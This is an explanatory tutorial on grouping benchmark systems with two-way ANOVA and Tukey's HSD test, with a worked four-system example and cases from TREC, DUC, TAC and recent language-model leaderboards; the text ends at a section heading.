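# Grouping benchmark systems with ANOVA and Tukey's HSD, and why raw leaderboard orderings can mislead

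## Why the order of a leaderboard is uncertain

A leaderboard is a table that ranks systems by their average score on a shared test set. The systems may be language models, search engines, programs that summarise text, or language models combined with software that lets them act as agents. Each system receives one score for every item in the test set, such as a document, search topic, question or coding task. Researchers cite leaderboards as evidence of progress, and companies use them to choose products, usually going by the order. But each average comes from a limited number of items, and with other items some systems would change places. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) followed by Tukey's HSD ("honestly significant difference") test is a long-established way to find out which gaps are too large to attribute to the choice of items. It groups together systems that have no demonstrable difference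 between them.

Take four systems, S1 to S4, that each process the same five documents and receive a score out of 100 on every one.

| Document | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 82 | 80 | 75 | 70 |
| D2 | 64 | 66 | 60 | 50 |
| D3 | 91 | 88 | 84 | 80 |
| D4 | 55 | 50 | 51 | 45 |
| D5 | 73 | 71 | 65 | 55 |
| **Mean** | **73** | **71** | **67** | **60** |

A leaderboard would print the bottom row and the order 1-2-3-4. Which parts of that order would survive five other documents?

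The order of the top two systems is uncertain. S1 leads S2 by two points on average, but S2 wins on D2. If D3 and D4 were replaced with two more documents like D2, S2 would take first place. The same kind of replacement would not put S4 above S1, because S4 trails S1 by at least ten points on every document. Even if the evaluator replaced D5, where S4 trails S1 by the most, the new document would have to favour S4 by 48 points to reverse the order. S3 is harder to place. It loses to S2 by four to six points on four documents and beats it by one point on D4.

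The order is uncertain because S1's lead over S2 varies from document to document. Differences in document difficulty alone would not make it uncertain. S1 gets 91 on D3 and 55 on D4, but if it had beaten S2 by exactly two points on every document, any five documents would have put S1 ahead. The lead between real systems also varies a good deal, as *A Statistical Analysis of the TREC-3 Data*, by Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein, found by comparing search engines query by query.

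### The items are a sample

The bottom row of the table shows each system's observed mean over five documents. A person choosing between S1 and S2 wants to know how they would do on all documents of that kind, not just these five. The mean over that larger population is the true mean, and the observed mean is an estimate of it. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of documents, so halving it takes four times as many documents.

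Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein used data from the third Text REtrieval Conference (TREC-3), a 1994 search-engine evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They explicitly treat its 50 queries as a random sample of all the queries that someone could put to the database. Their results apply to other queries only under that assumption.

The topics were not a random sample, though the way they were chosen was sensible for building a test. *Blind Men and Elephants* (Banks, Over and Zhang, 1999) describes how retired information analysts each proposed ten candidate topics and searched the collection for relevant documents. The organisers then chose fifty, taking into account the estimated number of relevant documents and the need to divide the work fairly. Strictly, the conclusions apply only to topics that similar people would produce in the same way, and these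 may not resemble what a library's users type.

Which system did better on the test set itself is a narrower question with a firmer answer. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, adds that two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the example, S1 did beat S2 on these five documents. If both programs always return the same output for the same input, that settles their order in benchmark accuracy. The order remains uncertain for the documents that nobody tested, and most people who quote a leaderboard are making a claim about those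 documents.

The order can be just as uncertain on much larger test sets than this one. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software engineering tasks from GitHub. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed a February 2026 snapshot of its leaderboard, which had 173 entries. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the third scored 78.8%, a difference of two tasks. Xu and colleagues drew 5,000 random samples from the tasks and ranked the entries on each. The tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third entry in 26.4%.

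Those percentages probably exaggerate the shuffling a little, because each sample held 268 tasks instead of 500, and smaller samples are noisier. The samples were smaller because resampling all 500 tasks gives unreliable answers when systems tie. Even so, the winner is not settled. Several models also shared the leading group on 12 of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) notes that leaderboards rarely make the uncertainty in their ranks explicit.

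### What a significance test decides

A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that S1 and S2 have the same true mean and the gap between them on these documents is due to chance. The test then measures how surprising the data would be if that were so.

The p-value measures how surprising a result is. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, defines it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. S1 leads S2 by 2, −2, 3, 5 and 2 points on the five documents, a total of 10. Suppose the systems are equally good, so that each gap keeps its size but a coin toss decides which system it favours. The five tosses can fall in 32 equally likely ways, and in eight of these one system leads by 10 points or more in total. The p-value is therefore 8/32,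 or 25%.

Before looking at the data, the evaluator chooses a significance level, usually 5%. If the p-value is at or below that level, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference significant. The p-value for S1's lead over S2 is 25%, so the lead is not significant at the 5% level.

A Type I error is declaring a difference that does not exist, and a Type II error is missing one that does. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein point out that the significance level sets the risk of a Type I error in advance, while the risk of a Type II error remains undetermined. The latter depends on the number of items, the variability of the scores, and the size of the true gap, which is unknown. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists, or one minus the risk of a Type II error.

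Tests on small test sets have very little power. S1 beats S4 on all five documents, by 10 to 18 points, which is hard to put down to luck. Yet the coin-tossing test returns a p-value of 2/32, or 6.25%, because one system wins every document in two of the 32 possible outcomes. This is the lowest p-value the test can return with five documents, so it can never find a significant difference at the 5% level. A test that assumes a particular shape for the noise, as ANOVA does, can give a significant result with five documents, but that result depends heavily on the assumption.

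A non-significant difference is not evidence that two systems perform equally. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, simulated search engines that truly differed from one another, ran them on 10, 30 or 50 topics, and counted how often various tests detected every difference. With few topics, the tests had almost no power by this measure. The standard is demanding, and a test that fails it may still find the largest gaps. But every pair the tests missed did differ, so reading those results as "no difference between the systems" would have been wrong.

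### Why testing each pair at 5% fails

So far there has been one pair of systems. A leaderboard has many, and it is tempting to run the same test on each pair in turn. With *m* systems the number of pairs is

k = m(m − 1)/2

which makes six pairs for the four systems of the example and fifteen for six systems.

Suppose six systems are equally good and an evaluator tests each of the fifteen pairs at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. If the tests were independent, the chance that all fifteen did so would be 0.95^15, or about 0.46. The evaluator would therefore have about a 54% chance of reporting at least one difference that does not exist.

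Statisticians call this quantity the family-wise error rate: the chance of at least one false "significant" result in a whole set of comparisons. Under independence it equals

1 − (1 − α)^k

where α is the significance level of each single test.

The independence assumption is false because pairs share systems. If S1 gets a lucky set of documents, it will look too good against S2, S3 and S4 at once, so errors tend to occur together in the same experiments instead of spreading over many. For six equally good systems with normally distributed noise and plenty of items, the family-wise error rate is about 37%, which is lower than the 54% calculated under independence but still far above the intended 5%.

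The chance of a false discovery rises quickly with the number of systems. TREC-3 had 42 runs, each a set of results submitted by a participant, which form 861 pairs. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein judged at least one false discovery almost certain. The independence assumption hardly matters at this scale. If all 42 runs had been equally good, 5% of the 861 tests, or about 43, would still have come out significant on average.

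Testing only the top system against the bottom one does not avoid the problem, because finding that pair means looking at all the others. Even if all the systems are equally good, some will be luckier than others on a given set of items, and a sorted table puts the luckiest and unluckiest at opposite ends. The more systems there are, the wider the gap between those two will be by chance alone. An ordinary test of two systems does not account for how the pair was chosen.

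Otero and colleagues checked the theory in a second simulation with sets of three, five and ten search engines that were equally good by construction. Uncorrected significance tests produced at least one false positive far more often than the intended 5% of the time. Otero and colleagues also cite an estimate by Ferro and Sanderson that 40% to 50% of the uncorrected significance tests in published information retrieval research are likely Type I errors.

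The remedy is to require a larger gap before calling any two systems different, and to increase that gap as the number of systems grows. Requiring a larger gap prevents more false results but also misses more true ones, so for a given set of items, a lower family-wise error rate generally means less power. Choosing a procedure for comparing many systems is largely a choice about how to make this trade-off.

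### The procedure and where it came from

ANOVA splits the variation in the score table into a part due to the systems, a part due to the items, and leftover noise. If the systems' part is large relative to the noise, the evaluator concludes that the systems are not all equal. Tukey's HSD then uses the noise to compute one minimum gap for all pairs of systems, large enough to hold the family-wise error rate at the chosen level. The evaluator sorts the systems by their means and gives a shared letter to those whose means differ by less than that gap.

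Researchers began evaluating language systems this way at TREC in the 1990s. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein ran an ANOVA on the TREC-3 scores and then grouped the runs with Scheffé's test, which is related to Tukey's. *TREC-6 Interactive Track Report* (Over, 1998) covered an interactive search experiment with twelve systems but only six topics. The ANOVA found a significant effect of the system, but the follow-up comparisons could not identify any pair that differed significantly.

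In the 2000s the procedure moved to automatic summarisation, at NIST's Document Understanding Conferences (DUC). In *Introduction to DUC-2002*, Over and Liggett (2002) used ANOVA with effects for the system and the document set, then Tukey's test to separate real differences from chance ones. They noted that as the required summaries became shorter, the noise increased and the groups became less distinct. By 2006 the procedure was standard. *Overview of DUC 2006* (Dang, 2006) compared 35 automatic systems on 50 topics, using an ANOVA for every measure of quality and Tukey's test at the 95% confidence level, and reported the results in tables that marked the groups with letters.

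## Separating systems from documents with analysis of variance

S4 scored 80 on document D3, which is more than S1 scored on D2, D4 or D5. That does not make S4 the better system. D3 is an easy document, on which every system got its highest score, and a fair comparison has to take the difficulty of the documents out of the scores first. Two-way analysis of variance does this by treating each score as a sum of four parts:

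score = overall mean + item effect + system effect + error

The model is called "two-way" because each score in the table belongs to one item and one system. *Block Designs*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes, applies the same model to four detergents and three kinds of stain. The detergents correspond to the systems and the stains, some harder to remove than others, to the items.

Estimating the parts takes only averages. The mean of all twenty scores in the example is 67.75. A system's effect is its own mean minus the overall mean, so S1, with a mean of 73, has an effect of +5.25. A document's effect is the mean of the four scores on it minus the overall mean: the systems averaged 85.75 on D3, which gives +18. For S2 on D2, the model predicts 67.75 + 3.25 − 7.75 = 63.25. S2 actually scored 66. The difference of 2.75 is the residual, which estimates the error. Here are all the effects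 and residuals:

| Document | Document effect | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | +9 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| D2 | −7.75 | −1.25 | +2.75 | +0.75 | −2.25 |
| D3 | +18 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| D4 | −17.5 | −0.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| D5 | −1.75 | +1.75 | +1.75 | −0.25 | −3.25 |
| **System effect** | | **+5.25** | **+3.25** | **−0.75** | **−7.75** |

The scores range from 45 to 91, but no residual is larger than 3.5 points, so document and system effects account for nearly all of the variation in the table.

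### From sums of squares to the F ratio

To put a number on "nearly everything", ANOVA adds up squares. With *m* systems and *n* items:

SS(systems) = n × the sum of the squared system effects

SS(items) = m × the sum of the squared item effects

SS(error) = the sum of the squared residuals

In the example, the sum of squares for systems is 5 × (5.25² + 3.25² + 0.75² + 7.75²) = 493.75. The sum of squares for documents is 4 × 774.375 = 3097.5, and the squared residuals add up to 60.5. Together they total 3651.75, which equals the sum of the squared differences between each of the twenty scores and the overall mean.

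The sums of squares are not directly comparable because they contain different numbers of independent quantities, called degrees of freedom. The four system effects must add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth, and the systems have m − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom. The documents likewise have n − 1 = 4. The residuals add up to zero along every row and every column, which leaves (m − 1)(n − 1) = 12. A sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom is a mean square. The mean square of the residuals, called the mean squared error (MSE), estimates the noise left after removing the system and document effects.

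| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 493.75 | 3 | 164.58 | 32.6 |
| Documents | 3097.50 | 4 | 774.38 | 153.6 |
| Error | 60.50 | 12 | 5.04 | |
| Total | 3651.75 | 19 | | |

The F ratio for systems is their mean square divided by the MSE, here 164.58 / 5.04 = 32.6. If all four systems had the same true mean, their observed means would differ only through noise, so both mean squares would estimate that noise and F would be around 1. True differences between systems raise only the numerator. With 3 and 12 degrees of freedom, F must exceed 3.49 to be significant at the 5% level. If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce an F of 32.6 or more about five times in a million.

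A significant F shows only that the four systems do not all have the same true mean. Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, call the hypothesis under test the "omnibus" null hypothesis, and rejecting it does not identify which systems differ. Three equally good systems and one bad one can produce the same F as a steady decline from first place to last, and the difference matters a good deal to a leaderboard's readers. An evaluator does not need a significant F before comparing pairs, and Ferro and Sanderson regard it as an error to run Tukey's test only when the F test has rejected its hypothesis.

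### Paired and unpaired analysis

Suppose the evaluator has the same twenty scores but no record of which document each one came from. The system means are still 73, 71, 67 and 60, and the systems' sum of squares is still 493.75. But the model no longer has a document effect, so the error sum of squares now includes the documents' 3097.5 as well as the original 60.5. The total is 3158 with 16 degrees of freedom, a mean square of 197.4. F falls from 32.6 to 164.58 / 197.4 = 0.83. Four identical systems would produce an F at least that high about half the time.

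The scores are the same, but the evaluator is now comparing the gaps between systems with the wrong kind of variation. S1's scores range from 55 to 91 because the documents differ, and any system's scores would vary for the same reason. This variation would matter if each system had processed its own five documents, since one system might have been given an easy set, but all four processed the same five.

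Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the algebra for two systems, A and B, whose scores come from the same questions. For the score differences,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

where the covariance measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Take S1 and S4. Their variances are 202.5 and 212.5, and their covariance is 202.5, so the paired variance is 415 − 405 = 10. An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance and works with 415. Over five documents the standard error of S1's 13-point lead is √(10/5), or 1.4 points, in the paired analysis and 9.1 points in the unpaired one. The lead is nine standard errors in one analysis and less than one and a half in the other, although S4 lost on every document.

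Miller expects scores on the same questions to be positively correlated even when the models are unrelated, and therefore calls the gain from pairing "free". The item effects do use up degrees of freedom, 4 of the 16 in the example, so an evaluator would do slightly better to ignore them if the items were all equally hard, which is rarely the case. *Randomized complete block designs* (Gregory, 2026) works through a less extreme case than the four systems here, in which six schedules for fertilising wheat were each tried once in each of four plots. The schedules differ significantly when the model includes the plots (F = 5.59, p = 0.004), but not when it leaves them out (F = 2.38, p = 0.08).

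The Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which succeeded DUC, ranked summarisers by their average score over sets of documents and compared them with an unpaired test. In *Ranking Human and Machine Summarization Systems*, Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2011) used a rank-based analysis of variance to test whether the document sets differed in difficulty, and found that they did (p < 10⁻¹²). They then compared every pair of the 66 summarisers in the 2008 data, eight of them human, using both a paired and an unpaired t-test at the 5% level. On ROUGE-2, an automatic measure that counts the two-word sequences a summary shares with human-written ones, the paired test found significant differences in 1,453 of the 2,145 pairs and the unpaired test in 1,243.

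A test is not automatically better because it finds more significant differences. Rankel and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the 1,453 differences are probably false, and nobody knows the true order of the 66 summarisers. But they had good reason to think that the machines and humans really differed. Judges rated the machines clearly lower, and every test on those ratings separated all 58 machines from all eight humans, so ROUGE-2 should separate them too. On ROUGE-2 scores, the paired t-test separated 409 of the 464 machine–human pairs, and the unpaired test separated 375. The extra machine–human differences were real ones that the unpaired test had missed.

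Rankel and colleagues also object to the unpaired test because its significance threshold assumes that the two sets of scores are independent, which isn't true of scores on shared documents. When they replaced the theoretical thresholds with simulated ones, the unpaired test still rejected the null hypothesis roughly 10% less often than a paired test.

Pairing helps more when the systems respond similarly to the items. For language models the gain is usually smaller than in the four-system example, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for two models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The gap needed for significance is 11 percentage points in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. Pairing removes the differences in difficulty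 between questions but not the luck of a single attempt. Averaging over many attempts at each question as well reduces the required gap to 2 to 4 points. In most of the benchmarks Wang examined, the models' own randomness adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

### Interaction between systems and queries

Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein fitted the two-way model to the 42 runs and 50 queries of TREC-3. Each score was a run's average precision on one query, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the relevant documents come early in the run's list of results. Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein obtained this table:

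| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 15.42 | 41 | 0.38 | 34.4 |
| Queries | 46.25 | 49 | 0.94 | 86.5 |
| Error | 21.93 | 2009 | 0.01 | |
| Total | 83.60 | 2099 | | |

(The F ratio of 34.4 was calculated with the MSE before rounding, 0.0109, rather than 0.01.) The queries account for 55% of the total variation and the runs for 18%. Leaving the queries out of the model would have cut the F ratio for runs to about 11. That is still highly significant, because TREC-3 had fifty queries and the runs' mean scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.42. Leaving out the items matters most when there are few of them or when the systems have similar scores.

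Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein noticed that the mean square for queries was much larger than the one for runs. They concluded that some approaches work well on some queries and other approaches on others, and suggested building a system that would choose an approach based on a query's characteristics. That conclusion does not follow from the comparison. A large mean square for queries shows only that some queries are harder than others for the runs on average, and differences in difficulty alone do not change the order of the runs.

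Their conclusion is about interaction, which is present when a system's advantage depends on the item. The two-way model leaves out interaction because it is additive, meaning that a system's effect is the same on every item. When each system has one score per item, interaction cannot have its own line in the table, because whatever the two effects don't explain goes into the residuals. Gregory writes that the error sum of squares in such a table "is really the interaction sum of squares". More precisely, it combines interaction and random noise, which the data cannot separate.

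There are, however, tests for particular forms of interaction. One, also by John Tukey, adds a single term to the model: a constant times the product of the system effect and the item effect. If the constant is not zero, the gaps between systems are wider on some items than on others. Banks and colleagues applied this test to the TREC-3 scores and got an F of 267 for the extra term. A more flexible test by Mandel, which gives each system its own sensitivity to the topic's difficulty, was also highly significant. Interaction was therefore certainly present, but its size is harder to determine. The additive model explained 73.8% of the variation, Tukey's term raised this to 76.8%, and Mandel's raised it to 78.2%. Banks and colleagues took these modest gains as a hint that the interaction might be small compared with the main effects, but warned that tests of specific forms can only set a lower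 limit on its size.

Neither test shows that the order of the systems changes from query to query, because the gaps between systems can vary in size without reversing. A query-by-query choice of approach would need the order to change. The order can also change without either test detecting an interaction. In the four-system example, Tukey's term has a sum of squares of only about 0.0001, but S2 beats S1 on D2 and S3 beats S2 on D4. Those reversals may be noise or a real interaction of some other form, and five documents with one score per system on each aren't enough to tell which.

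Distinguishing interaction from luck takes either repeated scores or a great many systems and items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) used many systems and items. Two language models, Phi and DeepSeek, had similar overall accuracy, yet on 2,158 items exactly one of the two was right. Some of this disagreement is luck, but in a separate group of 100 models, adding interaction to the statistical model improved its predictions of answers it had not seen, which luck would not do. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) used repeated runs instead, and split the variation in scores from many reasoning strategies and models into its sources. Item difficulty and the interactions of systems with items and benchmarks dominated, while effects of the run as a whole accounted for only about 1%. That 1% covers only shifts that affect a whole run. Answers that change from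 one attempt to the next on individual items are counted in the unexplained quarter of the variation.

Interaction mostly does not spoil the F test if the evaluator wants to know about items beyond the test set, because it is then part of the uncertainty in the ranking and belongs in the error. Gregory illustrates this for repeated measurements with a cabbage experiment that had five levels of nitrogen in two field plots and two measurements for each combination. The right denominator for the effect of nitrogen is the mean square for interaction, which gives F = 16.7. The standard command in the statistical language R instead divides by the variation between repeated measurements and prints 28.5. An evaluator who runs each model five times on a benchmark can make the same mistake. The variation between runs is the right error term for benchmark accuracy, but it is too small for generalized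 accuracy.

### The other assumptions and how to check them

The ANOVA model also assumes that the items are independent. Benchmarks often break this assumption by asking several questions about one text. DROP, a test of reading comprehension, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the standard error of a model's score on DROP was three times larger when the calculation accounted for which questions shared a passage. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.9 times larger when the calculation accounted for the shared questions. A plot of the residuals will not reveal the problem to an evaluator who does not know which items belong together, so the evaluator needs to find out how the benchmark was built. In an ANOVA, the simplest remedy is to treat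 each passage as one item and use the average over its questions as the score.

An error can also affect all of a system's scores. If a language model grades the answers and is biased toward one system's style, it will raise that system's score a little on every item, and the ANOVA will count the increase as part of the system's effect. The bias will not show up in the MSE, and adding items will not reveal it. Anand (2026) measured this in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using 350,000 judgments by nine language models. On two popular benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between the 42 systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variation in scores. The judges also disagreed about which systems were better, and only adding judges could average out that disagreement. The problem nearly vanished when the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each one.

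The normality assumption is less of a worry. The F distribution is exact only when the errors are normally distributed, and Purdue University recommends checking the residuals with a histogram, a formal test such as Shapiro–Wilk, or a QQ plot. A QQ plot compares the sorted residuals with the values a normal distribution would produce, and a roughly straight line suggests that the residuals are normal. With only twenty residuals, these checks can detect only large departures from normality. With hundreds of items, the shape of the individual errors matters little because averages over many items are close to normal.

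The equal-variance assumption matters because ANOVA uses a single figure, the MSE, to estimate the noise in every comparison. In the example, the variances of the paired differences range from 3.5 for S1 and S3 to 24 for S2 and S4, and their average over the six pairs is 10.08, exactly twice the MSE. A paired t-test uses each pair's own variance. ANOVA replaces all six with the average, which gives a steadier estimate of the noise from only five documents but makes the test too strict for some pairs and too lenient for others. With only two systems there is only one variance, so the F test and the paired t-test are equivalent.

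The usual check for unequal variance is to plot the residuals against the predicted scores and against the systems, and look for a fan shape or for one system with much more scatter. In the example, the squared residuals add up to 26.9 for S4 and 4.9 for S1, a ratio of about 5.5. Hartley's test compares the largest variance with the smallest, and with four systems and five documents it rejects equal variance only if the ratio is above roughly 20. The example therefore gives no real evidence that the variances are equal or that they are unequal.

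Hartley's test found some evidence against equal variance in TREC-3. This is common with scores that lie between 0 and 1. A run that averages 0.03 must score close to zero on almost every query, so its scores have less room to vary than those of a run that averages 0.4. The standard treatment is the arcsine transformation, which replaces each score with the arcsine of its square root and spreads out the values near 0 and 1. When Tague-Sutcliffe and Blustein repeated their analysis on the transformed scores, two more runs joined the 20 that the test could not separate from the leader, three runs left the bottom group, and little else changed. They also ran a test on ranks, which does not assume normal errors, and the results changed more, including the order of some runs. ANOVA tolerates moderate departures from normality and equal variance, as it evidently did here. Scores that are simply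 right or wrong depart much further from these assumptions.

### When scores are missing

The arithmetic in this section needs a complete table, because if scores are missing, the plain averages no longer cover the same documents. S3 beats S4 on every document, but if S4 had no scores on D2 and D4, the two hardest, it would average 68.3 over the other three and overtake S3, which averages 67 over all five.

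Fitting the two-way model by least squares solves this, because it compares S4 with the other systems only on the documents that S4 processed. It estimates that S4 would have averaged 59.9 on all five documents, close to its actual average of 60. However, the sum of squares attributed to the systems now depends on whether the analyst fits them before or after the documents. The documents should go in first.

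Missing scores are often part of the design. At TAC each human wrote summaries for only half of the document sets, so Rankel and colleagues compared each pair of summarisers on the sets that both had summarised. This is safe for a single pair, but different pairs are then compared on different documents. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) instead dropped a model with incomplete scores. It had no score for Gemini 3 Pro on a sycophancy test, and excluded that model from one analysis to keep the table complete. Five models remained, and the estimate of how reliably the benchmarks could tell them apart had a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

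All of these methods assume that whether a score is missing has nothing to do with what the score would have been. This is often false for software agents, since an agent is most likely to crash or run out of time on the tasks that are hardest for it. When a crash or timeout leaves a score missing, the evaluator should record it as a failure.

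## Testing every pair with Tukey's HSD

The F ratio of 32.6 does not identify which of the four systems differ. Tukey's test does that by comparing the gap between each pair of systems with the widest gap that luck alone would plausibly produce between the highest and lowest means if all the systems were equally good.

### The studentized range

Document difficulty moves all four systems' averages together, so it doesn't add to the error that remains in each average after the ANOVA. With *n* items, the typical size of that error is √(MSE/n), which in the example is √(5.04/5), or 1.00 point.

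The studentized range, written *q*, is the gap between the largest and smallest of several means, divided by this standard error:

q = (largest mean − smallest mean) / √(MSE / n)

The name comes from "Student", the pen name of William Gosset. He worked for Guinness and could not publish under his own name because of the company's confidentiality policy, as Abdi and Williams (2010) recount in *Newman-Keuls Test and Tukey Test*.

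With four equally good systems the gap between the best and the worst averages about 2.1 standard errors. With 42 it averages about 4.4. An evaluator testing at the 5% level needs the value of *q* that equally good systems exceed only 5% of the time. This critical value depends on the significance level, the number of systems and the error degrees of freedom. Abdi and Williams print a table of critical values, from which these come:

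| Error degrees of freedom | 2 systems | 4 systems | 10 systems | 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.46 | 4.90 | 6.49 | 7.59 |
| 12 | 3.08 | 4.20 | 5.39 | 6.21 |
| 120 | 2.80 | 3.68 | 4.56 | 5.13 |

The critical value *q* grows slowly with the number of systems. Going from 10 systems to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, but with 12 degrees of freedom it raises *q* by only 15%. Few degrees of freedom also raise *q*, because the MSE is then a rough estimate that may be too low.

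For two systems, *q* is √2 times the critical value of an ordinary t-test. With 12 degrees of freedom, that is √2 × 2.18 = 3.08. Some tables leave out the √2, so anyone using an unfamiliar table should check that its entry for two systems and 12 degrees of freedom is 3.08. Textbook tables often stop at 10 or 20 systems. Harter's *Tables of Range and Studentized Range* (1960) covers up to 100 systems, and the R function `qtukey` (R Documentation, *The Studentized Range Distribution*) computes values for any number. For spreadsheet users, Klasson's *A Simple but Accurate Excel User-Defined Function to Calculate Studentized Range Quantiles* (2019) supplies a formula that is usually within 1% of the exact value.

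Multiplying the critical value by the standard error turns it into a gap in the units of the scores:

HSD = q × √(MSE / n)

Two systems differ significantly if their means are further apart than this threshold. Adding items lowers the threshold because of the *n* under the square root.

### Why one threshold covers every pair

If all the systems are equally good, the evaluator makes a false claim whenever a gap exceeds the HSD. The gap between the top and bottom systems is the widest, so if it stays below the HSD, every other gap does too. The chance of at least one false claim is therefore the chance that the widest gap exceeds the HSD, and *q* is chosen to make that 5%. The pairs don't have to be independent, and it doesn't matter how many of them the evaluator looks at or in what order.

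The protection also holds when some systems truly differ, as they do on real leaderboards. Each observed mean is the sum of a true mean, a document effect shared by all systems, and the system's own error. The shared effect cancels when two systems are compared, so the error in their observed gap is the difference between their two errors. That difference can't exceed the range of all the errors, which stays within one HSD 95% of the time. So, whatever the true means are, there is a 95% chance that every observed gap in the table lies within one HSD of the true gap.

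Tukey's method gives a confidence interval for every pair of systems, equal to the observed gap plus or minus the HSD. Statisticians call these intervals simultaneous because the 95% confidence level applies to the whole set. An interval excludes zero exactly when the observed gap exceeds the HSD, so both criteria identify the same differences.

The family-wise error rate is exactly 5% when all the systems are equally good. It is lower when some are better than others, because fewer pairs can produce a false claim of a difference. These rates assume, as the ANOVA does, that errors are normal with equal variance, though a version of the test that shuffles the scores does not need normality.

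### The example, pair by pair

With four systems and 12 error degrees of freedom, *q* is 4.20, so

HSD = 4.20 × √(5.04 / 5) = 4.22 points

| Pair | Gap | Simultaneous 95% interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1–S2 | 2 | −2.2 to 6.2 | No |
| S2–S3 | 4 | −0.2 to 8.2 | No |
| S1–S3 | 6 | 1.8 to 10.2 | Yes |
| S3–S4 | 7 | 2.8 to 11.2 | Yes |
| S2–S4 | 11 | 6.8 to 15.2 | Yes |
| S1–S4 | 13 | 8.8 to 17.2 | Yes |

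S4 is worse than every other system, and S1 is better than S3. S2 does not differ significantly from either S1 or S3. The interval for the difference between S1 and S2 runs from 2.2 points in S2's favor to 6.2 points in S1's favor. S2's four-point lead over S3 falls just short of significance. If all four systems were equally good, at least one pair would differ by four points or more about 6% of the time.

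The evaluator who lost track of which document each score came from finds no significant difference between any two systems. Without document effects, the MSE is 197.4 with 16 degrees of freedom and *q* is 4.05, so the HSD is 25.4 points, while the widest gap in the table is 13.

The result for a pair also depends on which other systems are in the table. Without S4, the MSE falls from 5.04 to 3.08, because S4 had the largest residuals. With three systems and 8 degrees of freedom, *q* is 4.04 and the HSD is 3.17 points. S2's four-point lead over S3 is now significant, although neither system's scores have changed. Ferro and Sanderson treat this dependence as a strength, since both the noise estimate and the threshold adapt to the systems being compared. But an evaluator could also get a wanted result by dropping a system, so the list of systems needs to be settled before anyone sees the scores.

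Counting significant pairs is a poor way to judge a test set. In *IMS @ TREC 2017 Core Track*, Ferro built 330 search engines from the same open-source software by combining its components in every possible way, and ran them on 50 topics. On average precision, Tukey's test separated 15,693 of the 54,285 pairs, or 29%. Ferro then removed the 66 engines that indexed five-letter fragments instead of words, which work badly. Among the other 264, the test separated only 2% to 3% of the pairs on the same topics, because most of the original differences were between good engines and bad ones.

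### Whether the F test must come first

Many textbooks and courses teach students to run the F test first and go on to Tukey's test only if F is significant. The F test is unnecessary here because the 5% guarantee for Tukey's test doesn't depend on it. Also requiring a significant F can only remove findings, and it pushes the error rate below the level the evaluator chose. Ferro and Sanderson cite textbooks by Hsu and Sakai on this point. Wuensch, in *ANOVA vs Tukey HSD test*, quotes a 1959 article by Ryan that already said the newer methods need no initial F test.

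The order matters because the two tests can disagree. F depends on the spread of all the means, while Tukey's test depends on individual gaps. With ten systems and a large number of items, the critical values are 4.47 for *q* and 1.88 for F. If the first and last systems are 4.5 standard errors apart and the other eight sit exactly halfway between them, F is only 1.13. Equally good systems would produce an F at least that high about a third of the time. The gap between first and last is still significant by Tukey's test, so an evaluator who stopped at the F test would miss it.

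Now suppose that five of the ten systems tie for first place and the other five tie 4.4 standard errors below them. F is 5.4, far above the required 1.88, but no gap reaches the 4.47 standard errors that Tukey's test requires. The evaluator can be confident that the systems are not all equal but cannot name two that differ. The TREC-6 interactive track also found a significant system effect but no significant pair.

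The ANOVA is still necessary because it supplies the MSE. Researchers should choose Tukey's test before they see the results. *The Tukey HSD is not a Post Hoc Test* describes a researcher who finds a significant F, examines the means and only then picks Tukey's test over another correction. Choosing the test this way does not fully control the family-wise error rate.

Some procedures, such as the Hayter–Fisher test, do require a significant F. CBU statistics Wiki's *More on the Hayter-Fisher multiple comparison test* describes it as slightly more powerful than Tukey's. It uses the critical value for one system fewer than the table contains. In the example that value is 3.77, which gives a minimum gap of 3.79 points and makes S2's lead over S3 significant. Tukey's test does not find that lead significant, although both tests hold the family-wise error rate at 5%. Either result is defensible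 if the evaluator chose the test in advance, but not if they ran both and reported the more convenient one.

### More lenient tests

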